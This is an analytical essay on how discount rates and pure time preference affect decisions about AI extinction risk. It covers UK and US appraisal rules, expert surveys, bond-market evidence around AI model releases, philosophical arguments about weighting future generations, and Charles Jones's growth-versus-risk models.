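American rules have changed twice in three years. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to weigh costs against benefits, issued a new version of its Circular A-4 in November 2023, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023) recounts. It set a main rate of 2%. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked that version and reinstated the one from 2003, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications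 for Climate Policy*. Under the 2003 rules, agencies report results at both 3% and 7%. The 7% is based on the pre-tax return on private investment, not on the Ramsey rule. For a loss a century away, the value at 3% is 45 times the value at 7%.

(OMB also publishes a set of rates every year, which are easy to confuse with these. OMB (2026) states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.)

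The UK also used returns on private investment until 2003, when it adopted the present approach. Since 2018 HM Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years, according to its background to the review. For projects that last more than 50 years, officials repeat the calculation without pure time preference, partly because Stern concluded that such a preference was indefensible where it would irreversibly move wealth from future people to present ones.

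| | Rate for extra consumption | Weight after 100 years | Rate without the growth part | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2006 | 1.4% | 25% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 23% |
| HM Treasury, February 2026 guidance | 3.5% to year 30, 3% to year 75, then 2.5% | 5% | 1.5%, then 1.29%, then 1.07% | 28% |
| Freeman and Groom, proposal of June 2026 | 3%, 2.5%, then 2.25% | 8% | No separate rate | |
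| US, 2003 rules, reinstated | 3% and 7% | 5% and 0.1% | No separate rate | |
| US, 2023 rules, revoked | 2% | 14% | No separate rate | |

Freeman and Groom's proposal is independent advice, not Treasury policy. It would start the discount rate at 1.5% instead of 3% for projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in severe trouble, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A loss 100 years away would then keep about 34% of its weight. Measures against AI disasters would seem to qualify on the same grounds.

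### Why rates fall with distance

The Treasury lowers its rate for later years because nobody knows the right values of growth and the other inputs so far ahead. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, introduced the argument for doing this in 1998. A planner might think the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A loss 100 years away keeps 37% of its weight at 1% and 0.1% at 7%. The planner should average these weights, which gives about 18.5%, the same result as a constant rate of 1.7%. Averaging the rates instead would give 4%, at which the loss keeps 2% of its weight.

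The equivalent rate is 3.5% over 10 years and 1.1% over 500 years. Discounting at the high rate leaves almost nothing after 500 years, so nearly all the remaining weight comes from the possibility that the low rate is right. The planner should therefore discount the far future at close to the lowest rate she considers possible.

The economist Christian Gollier objected in 2004 that the same uncertainty makes the rate rise with distance if the planner compares values at the future date instead of today. He and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by showing that both methods give a rate that falls towards its lowest possible value once the calculation properly accounts for risk and for how people adjust their saving.

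Experts disagree considerably about discount rates, though less than the clash between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. In 2018 Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje published a survey of about 200 experts on discounting. The median recommended rate for long-term public projects was 2% and the mean was 2.3%, with answers ranging from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters could accept 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. For pure time preference, which is what matters for extinction, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the most common answer was zero.

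Some of the same researchers later put similar questions to philosophers and reported in 2023 that the philosophers favoured much the same climate policies as economists, for different reasons. Responses to another survey, which Freeman and Groom ran for their 2026 review, were again consistent with a 2% rate before any allowance for a project's risk, and respondents tended to think the Treasury's γ of 1 was too low. This agreement is reassuring for roads and flood defences but less so for AI, because experts may arrive at 2% by assuming either high growth and no time preference or low growth and positive time preference, and these assumptions lead to very different valuations of extinction.

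### Two decisions about AI

Discounting also gives an unlimited future a finite total value. If each year is worth 1 before discounting and the weight on future years falls at an annual rate ρ, the total is 1/ρ, which is 20 at 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

Return to the AI that would double welfare now but would otherwise arrive safely ten years later. A successful future is worth 2/ρ. Waiting forgoes an extra 1 in each of the first ten years, which comes to (1 − e^(−10ρ))/ρ after discounting. The break-even risk is the second amount divided by the first:

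p* = (1 − e^(−10ρ))/2

| Pure time preference | Break-even risk | Undiscounted horizon with the same break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 25 years |
| 3% | 13% | 39 years |
| 1% | 5% | 105 years |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,005 years |

In this example, discounting at ρ has almost the same effect as giving full weight to the first 1/ρ + 5 years and none to later years. A planner with a ρ of 3% effectively looks about as far ahead as the forty-year-old nurse, even though the planner's calculation includes everyone who will ever live.

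The formula uses the rate of pure time preference, so putting in the Treasury's 3.5% or the American 7% would be a mistake. At 7%, the break-even risk would be 25%. At 0.5%, the rate of pure time preference that the Treasury assumes and the median expert recommended, it is about 2.4%.

Weitzman's argument strongly affects the trustee's break-even risk. If she thinks a ρ of 5% and a ρ of 0.1% are equally reasonable, and counts a year of present welfare the same under both, she should average the amounts at stake rather than the two break-even risks. A successful future is worth 40 at the high rate and 2,000 at the low one. Waiting loses about 8 at the high rate and 10 at the low one. Her break-even risk is therefore about 0.9%, not far from the 0.5% she would accept if she were sure of the low rate.

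If the alternative is never to have AI, the break-even risk stays at 50% whatever the discount rate ρ is. But the discount rate becomes decisive again if AI brings a continuing risk. If AI permanently doubles welfare but adds a yearly extinction risk h, the chance of survival shrinks at rate h, on top of the discounting. The future is then worth 2/(ρ + h) with AI and 1/ρ without it, so deployment raises the total only if h is less than ρ.

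If we assume again that the 0.14% a year implied by the four AI models' forecasts lasts for ever and that every disaster means extinction, someone with a ρ of 0.5% should accept AI and someone with a ρ of 0.1% should refuse it, even if they agree on the facts about the technology.

The limit on h rises in proportion to the benefit. If AI made life ten times as good, h could be up to 9ρ. With no pure time preference and no other dangers, the limit is zero, which is why a continuing risk eventually outweighed any fixed benefit in the undiscounted examples.

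### When extinction risk is already in the rate

A discount rate often includes some allowance for catastrophe. Stern's 0.1% almost entirely represented the chance that humanity would not survive, since he rejected pure time preference. The Treasury's 1% is broader, covering disruptions such as natural disasters and a small premium for economic risk. It therefore doesn't imply that humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, as a 1% annual risk of extinction would.

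Including extinction risk in the discount rate is legitimate when a decision doesn't affect that risk. A new railway won't change the odds of human survival, and its benefits in 2100 depend on people being alive to use it. Decisions about AI do change those odds, so the future that follows from each choice needs a different rate.

If AI doubles welfare but adds an extinction risk of 1% a year in a world without other dangers, a planner with a ρ of 0.1% should calculate total discounted welfare as 1,000 without AI and 182 with it.

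| How the planner treats the 1% risk | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it once, only in the future with AI | 182 | 1,000 |
| Builds it into one rate for both futures | 182 | 91 |
| Builds it into the rate for both, then adds it again for AI | 95 | 91 |

In the middle row, the planner makes an error that is easy to miss. Using a rate of 1.1% for both futures discounts the safe future for a danger that only AI would create, which makes a terrible bargain look twice as good as refusing it. In the bottom row, the planner double counts in the strict sense, which makes AI look worse than it is. The planner still reaches the wrong answer, because the value given to the safe future is still far too low.

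A fixed rate can also understate the benefits of AI. Suppose other dangers pose a background risk of 0.2% a year, and a safe AI would double welfare and cut that risk to 0.05%. With ρ at 0.1%, the future is worth 333 without AI and 1,333 with it, so the break-even risk at launch is 75%. If the planner used a background risk of 0.2% in the discount rate for both futures, the one with AI would be worth only 667 and the break-even risk would be 50%.

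To avoid both errors, a planner can leave extinction out of the discount rate and instead multiply each year's welfare by the chance that humanity survives to that year. That chance can then differ between the futures.

Unlike extinction risk, the risk of a disaster that people survive lowers the discount rate. Freeman and Groom would subtract 0.5% for the chance of rare economic disasters, because money set aside today would be especially valuable to people who had become much poorer. The risk of an AI disaster that ruins the economy is therefore a reason to save more for the future, while the risk of one that kills everyone is a reason to save less, because nobody would be left to use the money.

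### What interest rates show about AI

If the Ramsey rule describes how people save, then real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, contain information about the growth and survival that investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these rates should rise if people expect AI to cause either very rapid growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or not to survive, so lenders would demand a higher return. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, while the 30% growth they use to define transformative AI implies 31%.

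To test the link with growth, they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar pattern using professional forecasts from 89 countries. They acknowledge that the first comparison contains less independent evidence than its number of data points suggests, because the periods overlap heavily.

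In the original post from January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. British rates have since stayed far below the predicted levels. Freeman and Groom report that the real yield on 30-year British government bonds was 2.2% in June 2026. It should have been above 20% if investors had been sure that growth of 30% would begin in ten years.

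This is strong evidence against investors being confident of an explosion in growth, but only weak evidence against their seeing a moderate risk of extinction. In the simple model, a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years makes a 30-year bond worth about 10% less, because in one case out of ten nobody is alive to spend the money. Spread over the bond's life, that adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield, a change that ordinary economic news could easily hide. Even a large rise in rates would not show whether investors expected extinction or abundance, since both expectations raise rates.

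Rates might also not rise at all, for several reasons. Chow and colleagues' formula has a term for uncertainty, which lowers the rate because people save more when they might end up poor. New kinds of goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people became. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". And if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, growth that enriches everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. The last two exceptions apply only to growth, so fear of extinction would still push rates up.

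A more direct test is to watch bond yields when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; updated July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It compares movements in US government bond yields around those dates with movements around randomly chosen dates in the same years. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. The 2025 version, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell.

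Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 of the releases, and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

With 30 events, chance is a serious worry. After correcting for the number of bonds examined, a fall this large would occur around random dates about 4% of the time when measured over 15 trading days either side of a release, and about 13% of the time over 30 days either side. For the 17 good-news releases, the figures were 0.7% and 4%. Dropping any three events did not change the direction of the good-news result, though dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. Something probably did happen to yields around these dates, but the evidence for what happened is much weaker.

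Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases, that yearly chance would have fallen by almost 3 points, which is hard to believe. They also checked the role of extinction by comparing bond prices. A chance of extinction lowers the value of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in the same proportion, so a change in that chance would not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds with longer maturities, so extinction can't be the whole explanation.

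Other explanations drop the assumption that one typical investor stands for everybody. In a 2026 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). According to Andrews and Farboodi, this could happen if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds expect their wages to lose value and so save more. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that rates would rise before the technology arrived, because households would compete to build up the wealth that would decide their share of automated labour. Models can therefore predict higher or lower rates, depending on their assumptions about who gains.

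Another possibility is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but it hardly changed. None of the explanations easily accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases may have been mildly good news, since another Metaculus forecast, of the chance that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose slightly on average around them.

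Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate within the Federal Reserve over what AI will do to interest rates. AI's effect on interest rates could also affect Britain's discount rate, because Freeman and Groom used bond yields as one check on their 2% rate and recommend an early review if yields or growth forecasts move far from it. If expectations of AI raised yields and officials raised the discount rate to match, distant losses would count for less in public decisions. That would make sense for lost income among much richer future people, but not for the risk that AI kills everyone.

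## Whether later welfare should count for less

Economic growth doesn't reduce the weight of a future year of life, so the weight a planner gives to a distant extinction depends on whether she has a good reason to set pure time preference above zero. At a rate of 1.1% a year, the average answer in Drupp and colleagues' survey, a life lost 200 years from now counts for about a ninth of a life lost today.

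### The case for equal weight

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Greaves's survey, *Discounting for climate change*, traces the same view to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Ramsey and Sidgwick were utilitarians, but Mogensen points out in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* (δ is another symbol for ρ) that John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference.

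The basic argument against counting later welfare for less is that the date of someone's life has no bearing on how much she suffers or what she deserves. In an example from Greaves, Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and the choice would affect nobody else. A planner with a ρ of 1% would still prefer the earlier life unless the later one were about 2.7 times as good. Nobody can choose when to live, but it is hard to see how the planner could justify that preference to Sarah.

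The planner also has to decide how to weigh past welfare. If its weight rises by 1% for each year she looks back, a death in 1926 was 2.7 times as bad as a death now, which is absurd. If she discounts only the future, her judgments change as time passes. Greaves describes Ben, who discounts his own future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he thinks both days matter equally and wishes he had chosen two, and he could have predicted this on Monday. Greaves considers this less serious than making a plan you know you will abandon halfway, but it is still an odd way to make decisions.

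### Reasons that are not about time

In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit examined the usual reasons for discounting. They argued that each is a reason to care about some factor other than time, one that often changes as time passes but doesn't have to.

Distant effects are often less certain, but a planner can allow for that by multiplying each effect by its probability. Later people may be richer, which makes extra income less valuable to them, but they may also be poorer. Money saved today can earn interest, so a pound now can buy more than a pound later, but a life saved today cannot be invested to produce more lives later. And if we owe more to our children than to strangers, that is because of our relationship with them rather than when they were born.

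Cowen later applied this conclusion to the Ramsey rule. If we refuse to favour earlier generations, ρ drops out over the long run and the part that depends on growth remains.

### Futures without end

The economists Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) found a problem with equal weight when the future never ends. Treating all generations alike then conflicts with other conditions that look harmless. A simple version of the conflict goes like this:

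1. Suppose that exactly one generation has a good life, worth 1, and every other generation's life is worth 0. If all generations count equally, it makes no difference whether the lucky one is the first or the millionth.
2. One good generation is better than none.
3. Suppose also that a small change to the future makes only a small difference to its value, and that any change counts as small if it is far enough away.
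4. As the lucky generation moves further away, the value of the future must then approach that of a future with no good generation at all. But by step 1 its value never changes.

Discounting removes the conflict, because the good generation's value then shrinks towards zero as it moves further into the future. But someone who believes in equal weight can reject step 3, since "far enough away to count as small" is close to what she denies. Koopmans and Diamond's results use versions of this condition that less obviously presuppose unequal weight. Greaves cites Svensson (1980), who questioned the condition and showed that equal treatment is compatible with a complete ranking of futures if one keeps only the other conditions.

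The economist Kenneth Arrow called Koopmans's argument "crushing" in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), and restated it using an example about investment. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each loaf it gives up provides later people with a thousandth of a loaf every year, for ever. If later welfare counts equally, the loss is finite and the total gain is infinite, so the first generation should keep giving up loaves until it has almost nothing left.

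One reply is that humanity will die out eventually, so the gains aren't infinite. Another, which Greaves credits to the economist Partha Dasgupta, is that even if the infinite case requires a positive rate, a tiny one is enough. At 0.0001% a year, a life a thousand years away keeps 99.9% of its weight. The results of Koopmans and Diamond therefore can't justify a rate anywhere near 1%. However, such a low rate does little to reduce the sacrifice expected of Arrow's first generation, because each loaf it gives up would still bring later people a discounted total of 1,000 loaves.

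### How much the present would have to save

Ramsey had already noticed that equal weight seems to require enormous saving. He assumed a community that lasts for ever and a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. John Maynard Keynes showed him a short way to derive the rule for saving. If a family saves £300 a year, saving £1 less delays its progress towards Bliss by 1/300 of a year. The family then loses 1/300 of the yearly gap between its present enjoyment and Bliss. It is saving the right amount when that loss equals the enjoyment it would get from spending the pound.

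Ramsey applied the rule to a family with an income of £500. In his illustrative figures, the family gets 3 units of enjoyment a year from spending £200, compared with 8 at Bliss, and would get another 1/60 of a unit from spending one more pound. The gap is 5 units, so the family should save 5 × 60 = £300, or three-fifths of its income. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

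Arrow used a simple economy in which all output comes from capital. With no pure time preference, the best share of income to save is 1/γ, whatever return the capital earns. He took γ to be 1.5 at most, which would mean saving at least two-thirds of income. He found this unacceptable and concluded, very tentatively, that pure time preference should be about 1%.

But setting ρ at 1% doesn't reduce the required saving much. In the same model, if capital returns r a year, the best share to save is (1 − ρ/r)/γ. With a return of 5% and γ at 1.5, raising ρ from zero to 1% cuts saving only from 67% to 53%. Cutting it to 20% would take a ρ of 3.5%. With ρ at zero, raising γ to 3 would cut saving to 33%. Greaves notes that some economists conclude that γ must be higher than Arrow assumed, while others point out that faster technical progress also reduces the required saving. So the argument shows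 that something in the model is wrong, but not that the mistake is setting ρ to zero.

Three years before Arrow's lecture, Cowen and Parfit pointed out that someone can value all welfare equally without accepting a duty to produce as much of it as possible. The nurse can believe that a stranger's welfare matters as much as her own without having a duty to give away two-thirds of her salary. A planner could likewise count all generations equally and set a separate limit on what she may demand of the present one.

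This seems better than discounting, which changes which option is chosen even when the present generation gives up nothing. Suppose a government must choose between two sites for dangerous waste that cost the same. One will leak in 200 years and kill 100 people, and the other will leak in 400 years and kill 300. A planner with a ρ of 1% would choose the site that kills 300, even though the present generation, which she wanted to protect from excessive sacrifice, would pay the same for either site.

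Arrow ended up closer to the idea of a limit. He suggested that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight while treating all later generations alike. He cited a 1994 survey in which people gave benefits 100 years away hardly more weight than benefits 200 years away, which a constant yearly discount rate could not explain.

Arrow also argued that a series of such generations could save as if they discounted the future at a constant rate, even though none of them does. Each generation decides only how much capital to pass on, and it expects the next to favour itself too. If he is right, saving rates are poor evidence of how much people think distant generations matter. But his argument assumes that no generation controls the future, and he excluded irreversible investments. A generation that caused human extinction would decide for all its successors.

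### Care for nearer generations

Most people care more about their children than about strangers, and few think this is wrong. The next generation consists of our children and the one after that of our grandchildren, so perhaps we may give each generation a little less weight than the one before. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". He argues that it doesn't treat later people as inferior, just as he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status.

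Parfit objected that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees. He thinks that if a runaway trolley were heading for five people, a parent would have a much stronger reason not to divert it onto her own child than not to divert it onto a stranger. This shows that people have an extra reason not to harm their own family, but hardly that they may be careless about harming others.

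He also points out that major decisions change who is born. A few centuries from now, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed if we had chosen differently, so on some views our choice can't have harmed them. That is a problem for any theory that relies on the idea of harming future people, whatever it says about discounting.

Mogensen largely accepts Parfit's other objection, that kinship can't justify a constant rate. Family ties add to the concern we owe everybody, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At a ρ of 1.5%, welfare in 500 years has 1/1,710 of its present weight. To defend that, we would have to value one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests the weight should never fall below 1/500.

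That minimum greatly changes the trustee's calculation. At a constant discount rate of 1.5%, a million years without AI are worth about 67 years of present life. If the weight stops falling at 1/500, they are worth more than 2,000 years. If AI would double welfare and waiting ten years would make it safe, her break-even risk for using it now falls from 7% to about 0.2%. Mogensen accepts that people now could still be required to make great sacrifices if the future population is large enough.

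A discount rate that falls with distance in time makes generations disagree. Ramsey gave the example of people who discount the next fifty years more steeply than later ones. In 1928 they would compare 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Koopmans ruled this out with an axiom called stationarity, under which a preference between two changes stays the same if both are delayed by the same amount. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* calls it the most debatable of his axioms. Mogensen argues that such disagreement isn't irrational, because different generations are different people with different loyalties, a defence that doesn't apply to Ben's choices about doughnuts.

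The idea is also limited when a rich country has to choose between helping poor people abroad now and helping those people's descendants. Most of the country's citizens have no family ties to either group, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the earlier one. Mogensen replies that some decisions, such as how to regulate the risks from AI, belong to humanity as a whole.

Mogensen imagines two parents who each have a child drowning, alongside a stranger. They can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither parent has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, all future people are descendants of present humanity taken together. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity is organized enough to have reasons of its own. His reply also fits badly when one government or company deploys AI without asking anyone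 else, because nobody has then decided on behalf of all the parents.

### One person's impatience and a planner's

The nurse may want a holiday this year more than an equally good one in ten years. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) argues that we can't entirely dismiss such a preference, even if it is irrational. Some utilitarians think what matters is whether people get what they want, and many ordinary wants, such as wanting a basketball team to win, also have no deeper justification. But this defence doesn't extend to trade-offs between generations, because those trade-offs involve different people.

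Even if we respect everybody's impatience, that gives us no reason to put the nurse's whole life ahead of the life of a woman born in 2126. The nurse cares more about 2027 than about 2050, and the other woman will care more about her childhood than about her old age. If each discounts her own future at 1% a year and lives for 80 years, each life comes to about 55 weighted years, counted from birth. A planner who discounts at 1% a year from today gives the life that starts in 2126 only about 20. The planner has used each person's preference about her own life to rank one person's life below another's.

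### Whether governments should follow voters

Greaves sets out a democratic argument for a positive rate. Governments should act on their citizens' preferences, and citizens discount their future welfare, so governments should discount it too.

Much of the evidence for citizens' impatience, however, concerns their own lives. Someone who spends her bonus instead of saving it hasn't expressed a view about people in 2200. Responses to the 1994 survey's questions about saving lives in the distant future didn't follow a constant discount rate either. A government that wants to follow public opinion should therefore ask voters directly about later generations rather than infer their views from how they borrow and save.

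Voters might still say that later people matter less. But people not yet born can't vote on the decisions that will affect them, as those affected by an ordinary democratic decision can. Arrow similarly says that decisions about the distant future can't result from a social contract, since only the present generation takes part. That doesn't entitle officials to overrule the public whenever they think it short-sighted. Parfit separated the question of who should decide from the question of what is right. A finance ministry may have to use the discount rate that parliament sets, but a voter can't settle what that rate should be by asking what voters prefer.

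### A harm to people not yet born

Suppose deploying an AI system now would kill a million people in 200 years, or in 2,000 years, without ending humanity. The table shows how many deaths today would matter as much in each case, leaving aside whether people who are not yet born, and might never be, count at all.

| View of later welfare | In 200 years | In 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| It counts equally | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
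| A rate of 0.0001%, to deal with infinite futures | 999,800 | 998,000 |
| The present generation counts double and all later ones alike | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Kinship, at Mogensen's minimum weight | At least 2,000 | At least 2,000 |
| A constant 1% a year | 135,000 | 0.002 |

If the system would also save 10,000 lives today, most of these views would reject it at either date. Someone who discounts for kinship might accept it, depending on how far the weight stays above Mogensen's minimum. With a constant 1% discount rate, the planner should refuse if the deaths are 200 years away, but if they are 2,000 years away she should go ahead even to save a single life today. Partiality towards our own children can't justify going ahead to save one life, because even at the minimum weight the million later deaths matter as much as 2,000 deaths now.

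## Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The choice of ρ mattered a great deal in the examples above, but it makes no difference in the simplest economic model of how large a chance of extinction people should accept for faster growth from AI. Charles Jones set out this model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and published it in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His answer depends mainly on how much people who are already rich benefit from extra money. He finds that longer lives would change the answer a great deal, but the results below assume that mortality stays the same.

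### What a year of life is worth

Jones compares growth and extinction in a common unit, which he derives from the prices people put on small risks of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying values her life, in this limited sense, at $10 million, a typical American figure. The nurse has 40 years left, so a year of her life is worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption, is about six.

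With v at 6, a 1% chance of losing everything is about as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption. By this rough measure, a year of 10% growth is worth a 1% risk of extinction, which is equivalent to a 6% cut, but not a 2% risk, which is equivalent to a 12% cut.

However, v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and each extra dollar adds less to their utility. How fast v rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

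### The ceiling

When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare stays below a fixed limit.

Jones writes the welfare of a year of life as ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Death has a value of zero. He chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 today, which also makes a year of life at today's consumption worth 6 units for any γ. The table shows what a year of life would be worth to richer people.

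| γ | Today | Twice as rich | 10 times | 55 times | Infinitely rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.98 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, and doubling today's consumption would provide half of that improvement. The other half is a small gain to set against a large chance of extinction.

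### How long to run the AI

In the simple model, people can run an AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and everyone faces a continuing risk h. Jones treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which any survivors' consumption stays constant forever.

1. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a survival chance of e^(−hT).
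2. Expected welfare is e^(−hT) × u(c) × N/ρ, where N is the number of people and 1/ρ is the discounted length of the future.
3. One more year of AI makes everyone richer by a share g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to the welfare of each later year. It also brings a chance h of losing u(c) in each of those years.
4. The extra year is worthwhile while g × c × u′(c) is larger than h × u(c). Since v is u(c)/(c × u′(c)), the best time to stop is when v = g/h.

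Both N and ρ cancel at step 3. The extra wealth and extinction would both be permanent, so a planner who cares less about the future discounts the gain and the loss in the same proportion. This is also why the break-even risk stayed at 50% at every horizon when the alternative to AI was never having it.

With g at 10% and h at 1%, the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. Jones gets these results:

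| γ | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Under log utility, v is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. With γ at 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57%. If h is 2% instead of 1%, g/h falls to 5. Since v starts at 6, the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Switching it on is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

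Under log utility, making the AI safer increases the total risk of extinction that the planner should accept. If the annual risk h falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner should run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. As h approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. With γ at 2, the same halving raises the total only from 4% to 5%, and further reductions in h bring it down towards zero.

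ρ cancels only under the unrealistic assumption that the economy stops growing once the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the model to allow 2% growth without AI. With γ close to 1, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

Patience also starts to matter. Under log utility the stopping rule becomes v + g0/ρ = (g − g0)/h, where g0 is growth without AI. With g0 at 2% and h at 1%, the right-hand side is 8. A planner with a ρ of 4% should run the AI for 15 years, one with a ρ of 2% should run it for ten, and one with a ρ of 1% or less should never start. A more patient planner stands to lose more from extinction because she gives more weight to later people, who would have grown rich without the AI. Her only gain from running it for another year is that everyone becomes permanently 8% richer.

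### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk, p, at deployment. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever, compared with 2% if people never deploy the AI. The question is how large p can be before deployment lowers expected value.

Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year and discounts it at a net rate D = ρ − b + m, where ρ is the rate of time preference, b the birth rate and m the mortality rate. Births offset time preference by making later populations larger, and deaths add to it by making them smaller. He sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so D is 2%. He also considers a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, to see how much extinction risk the most extreme growth could justify.

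| γ | p* for 10% growth | p* for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With γ at 1.01, welfare has a ceiling almost 18 times as high as present welfare, so a planner could still gain a lot by taking the risk. With γ at exactly 1, a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he and many other economists concentrate on γ above 1. With γ at 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk the planner should accept, because 10% growth soon takes people close to the ceiling anyway.

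For infinite consumption, the break-even risk has a simple formula:

p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g0/D)

The first part is the share of a successful future's value that AI would add if people otherwise stayed as rich as they are today. With γ at 2 and v at 6, it is 1/7, because the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 7. The second part accounts for growth without AI, which moves people towards the same ceiling more slowly. With γ at 2 and growth at 2%, the distance to the ceiling halves every 35 years. When D is also 2%, the second part is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, so p* is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%.

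If D is 0.55%, the second part falls to about 0.22 and p* to 3.1%. As D approaches zero, so does p*. Patience makes this gamble less acceptable because AI only gets people to the ceiling sooner, while extinction removes all the years they would have spent near it. Without discounting, and with γ at 2, infinite wealth now instead of 2% growth is worth about eight extra years of present-day life per person, however long humanity lasts, so a trustee who counts a million years should not risk much for it.

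### When patience favours the gamble

Under log utility, patience can have the opposite effect on a one-time gamble. The next table applies Jones's welfare functions to a constant population that faces a one-time risk, followed by growth of 10% instead of 2%. It weights every year up to the horizon equally.

| Horizon | p* with γ at 1 | p* with γ at 2 | p* with γ at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (the minister) | 6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
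| 40 years (the nurse) | 20% | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 years (the trustee) | 71% | 0.6% | 0.15% |

Over ten years, the three columns are similar because growth has had little time to make anyone rich, so the minister could decide without settling the value of γ. Over 1,000 years, the log planner accepts a risk almost 500 times as large as the planner with γ at 3 does, although both agree about the growth, the danger and the value of a year of life today.

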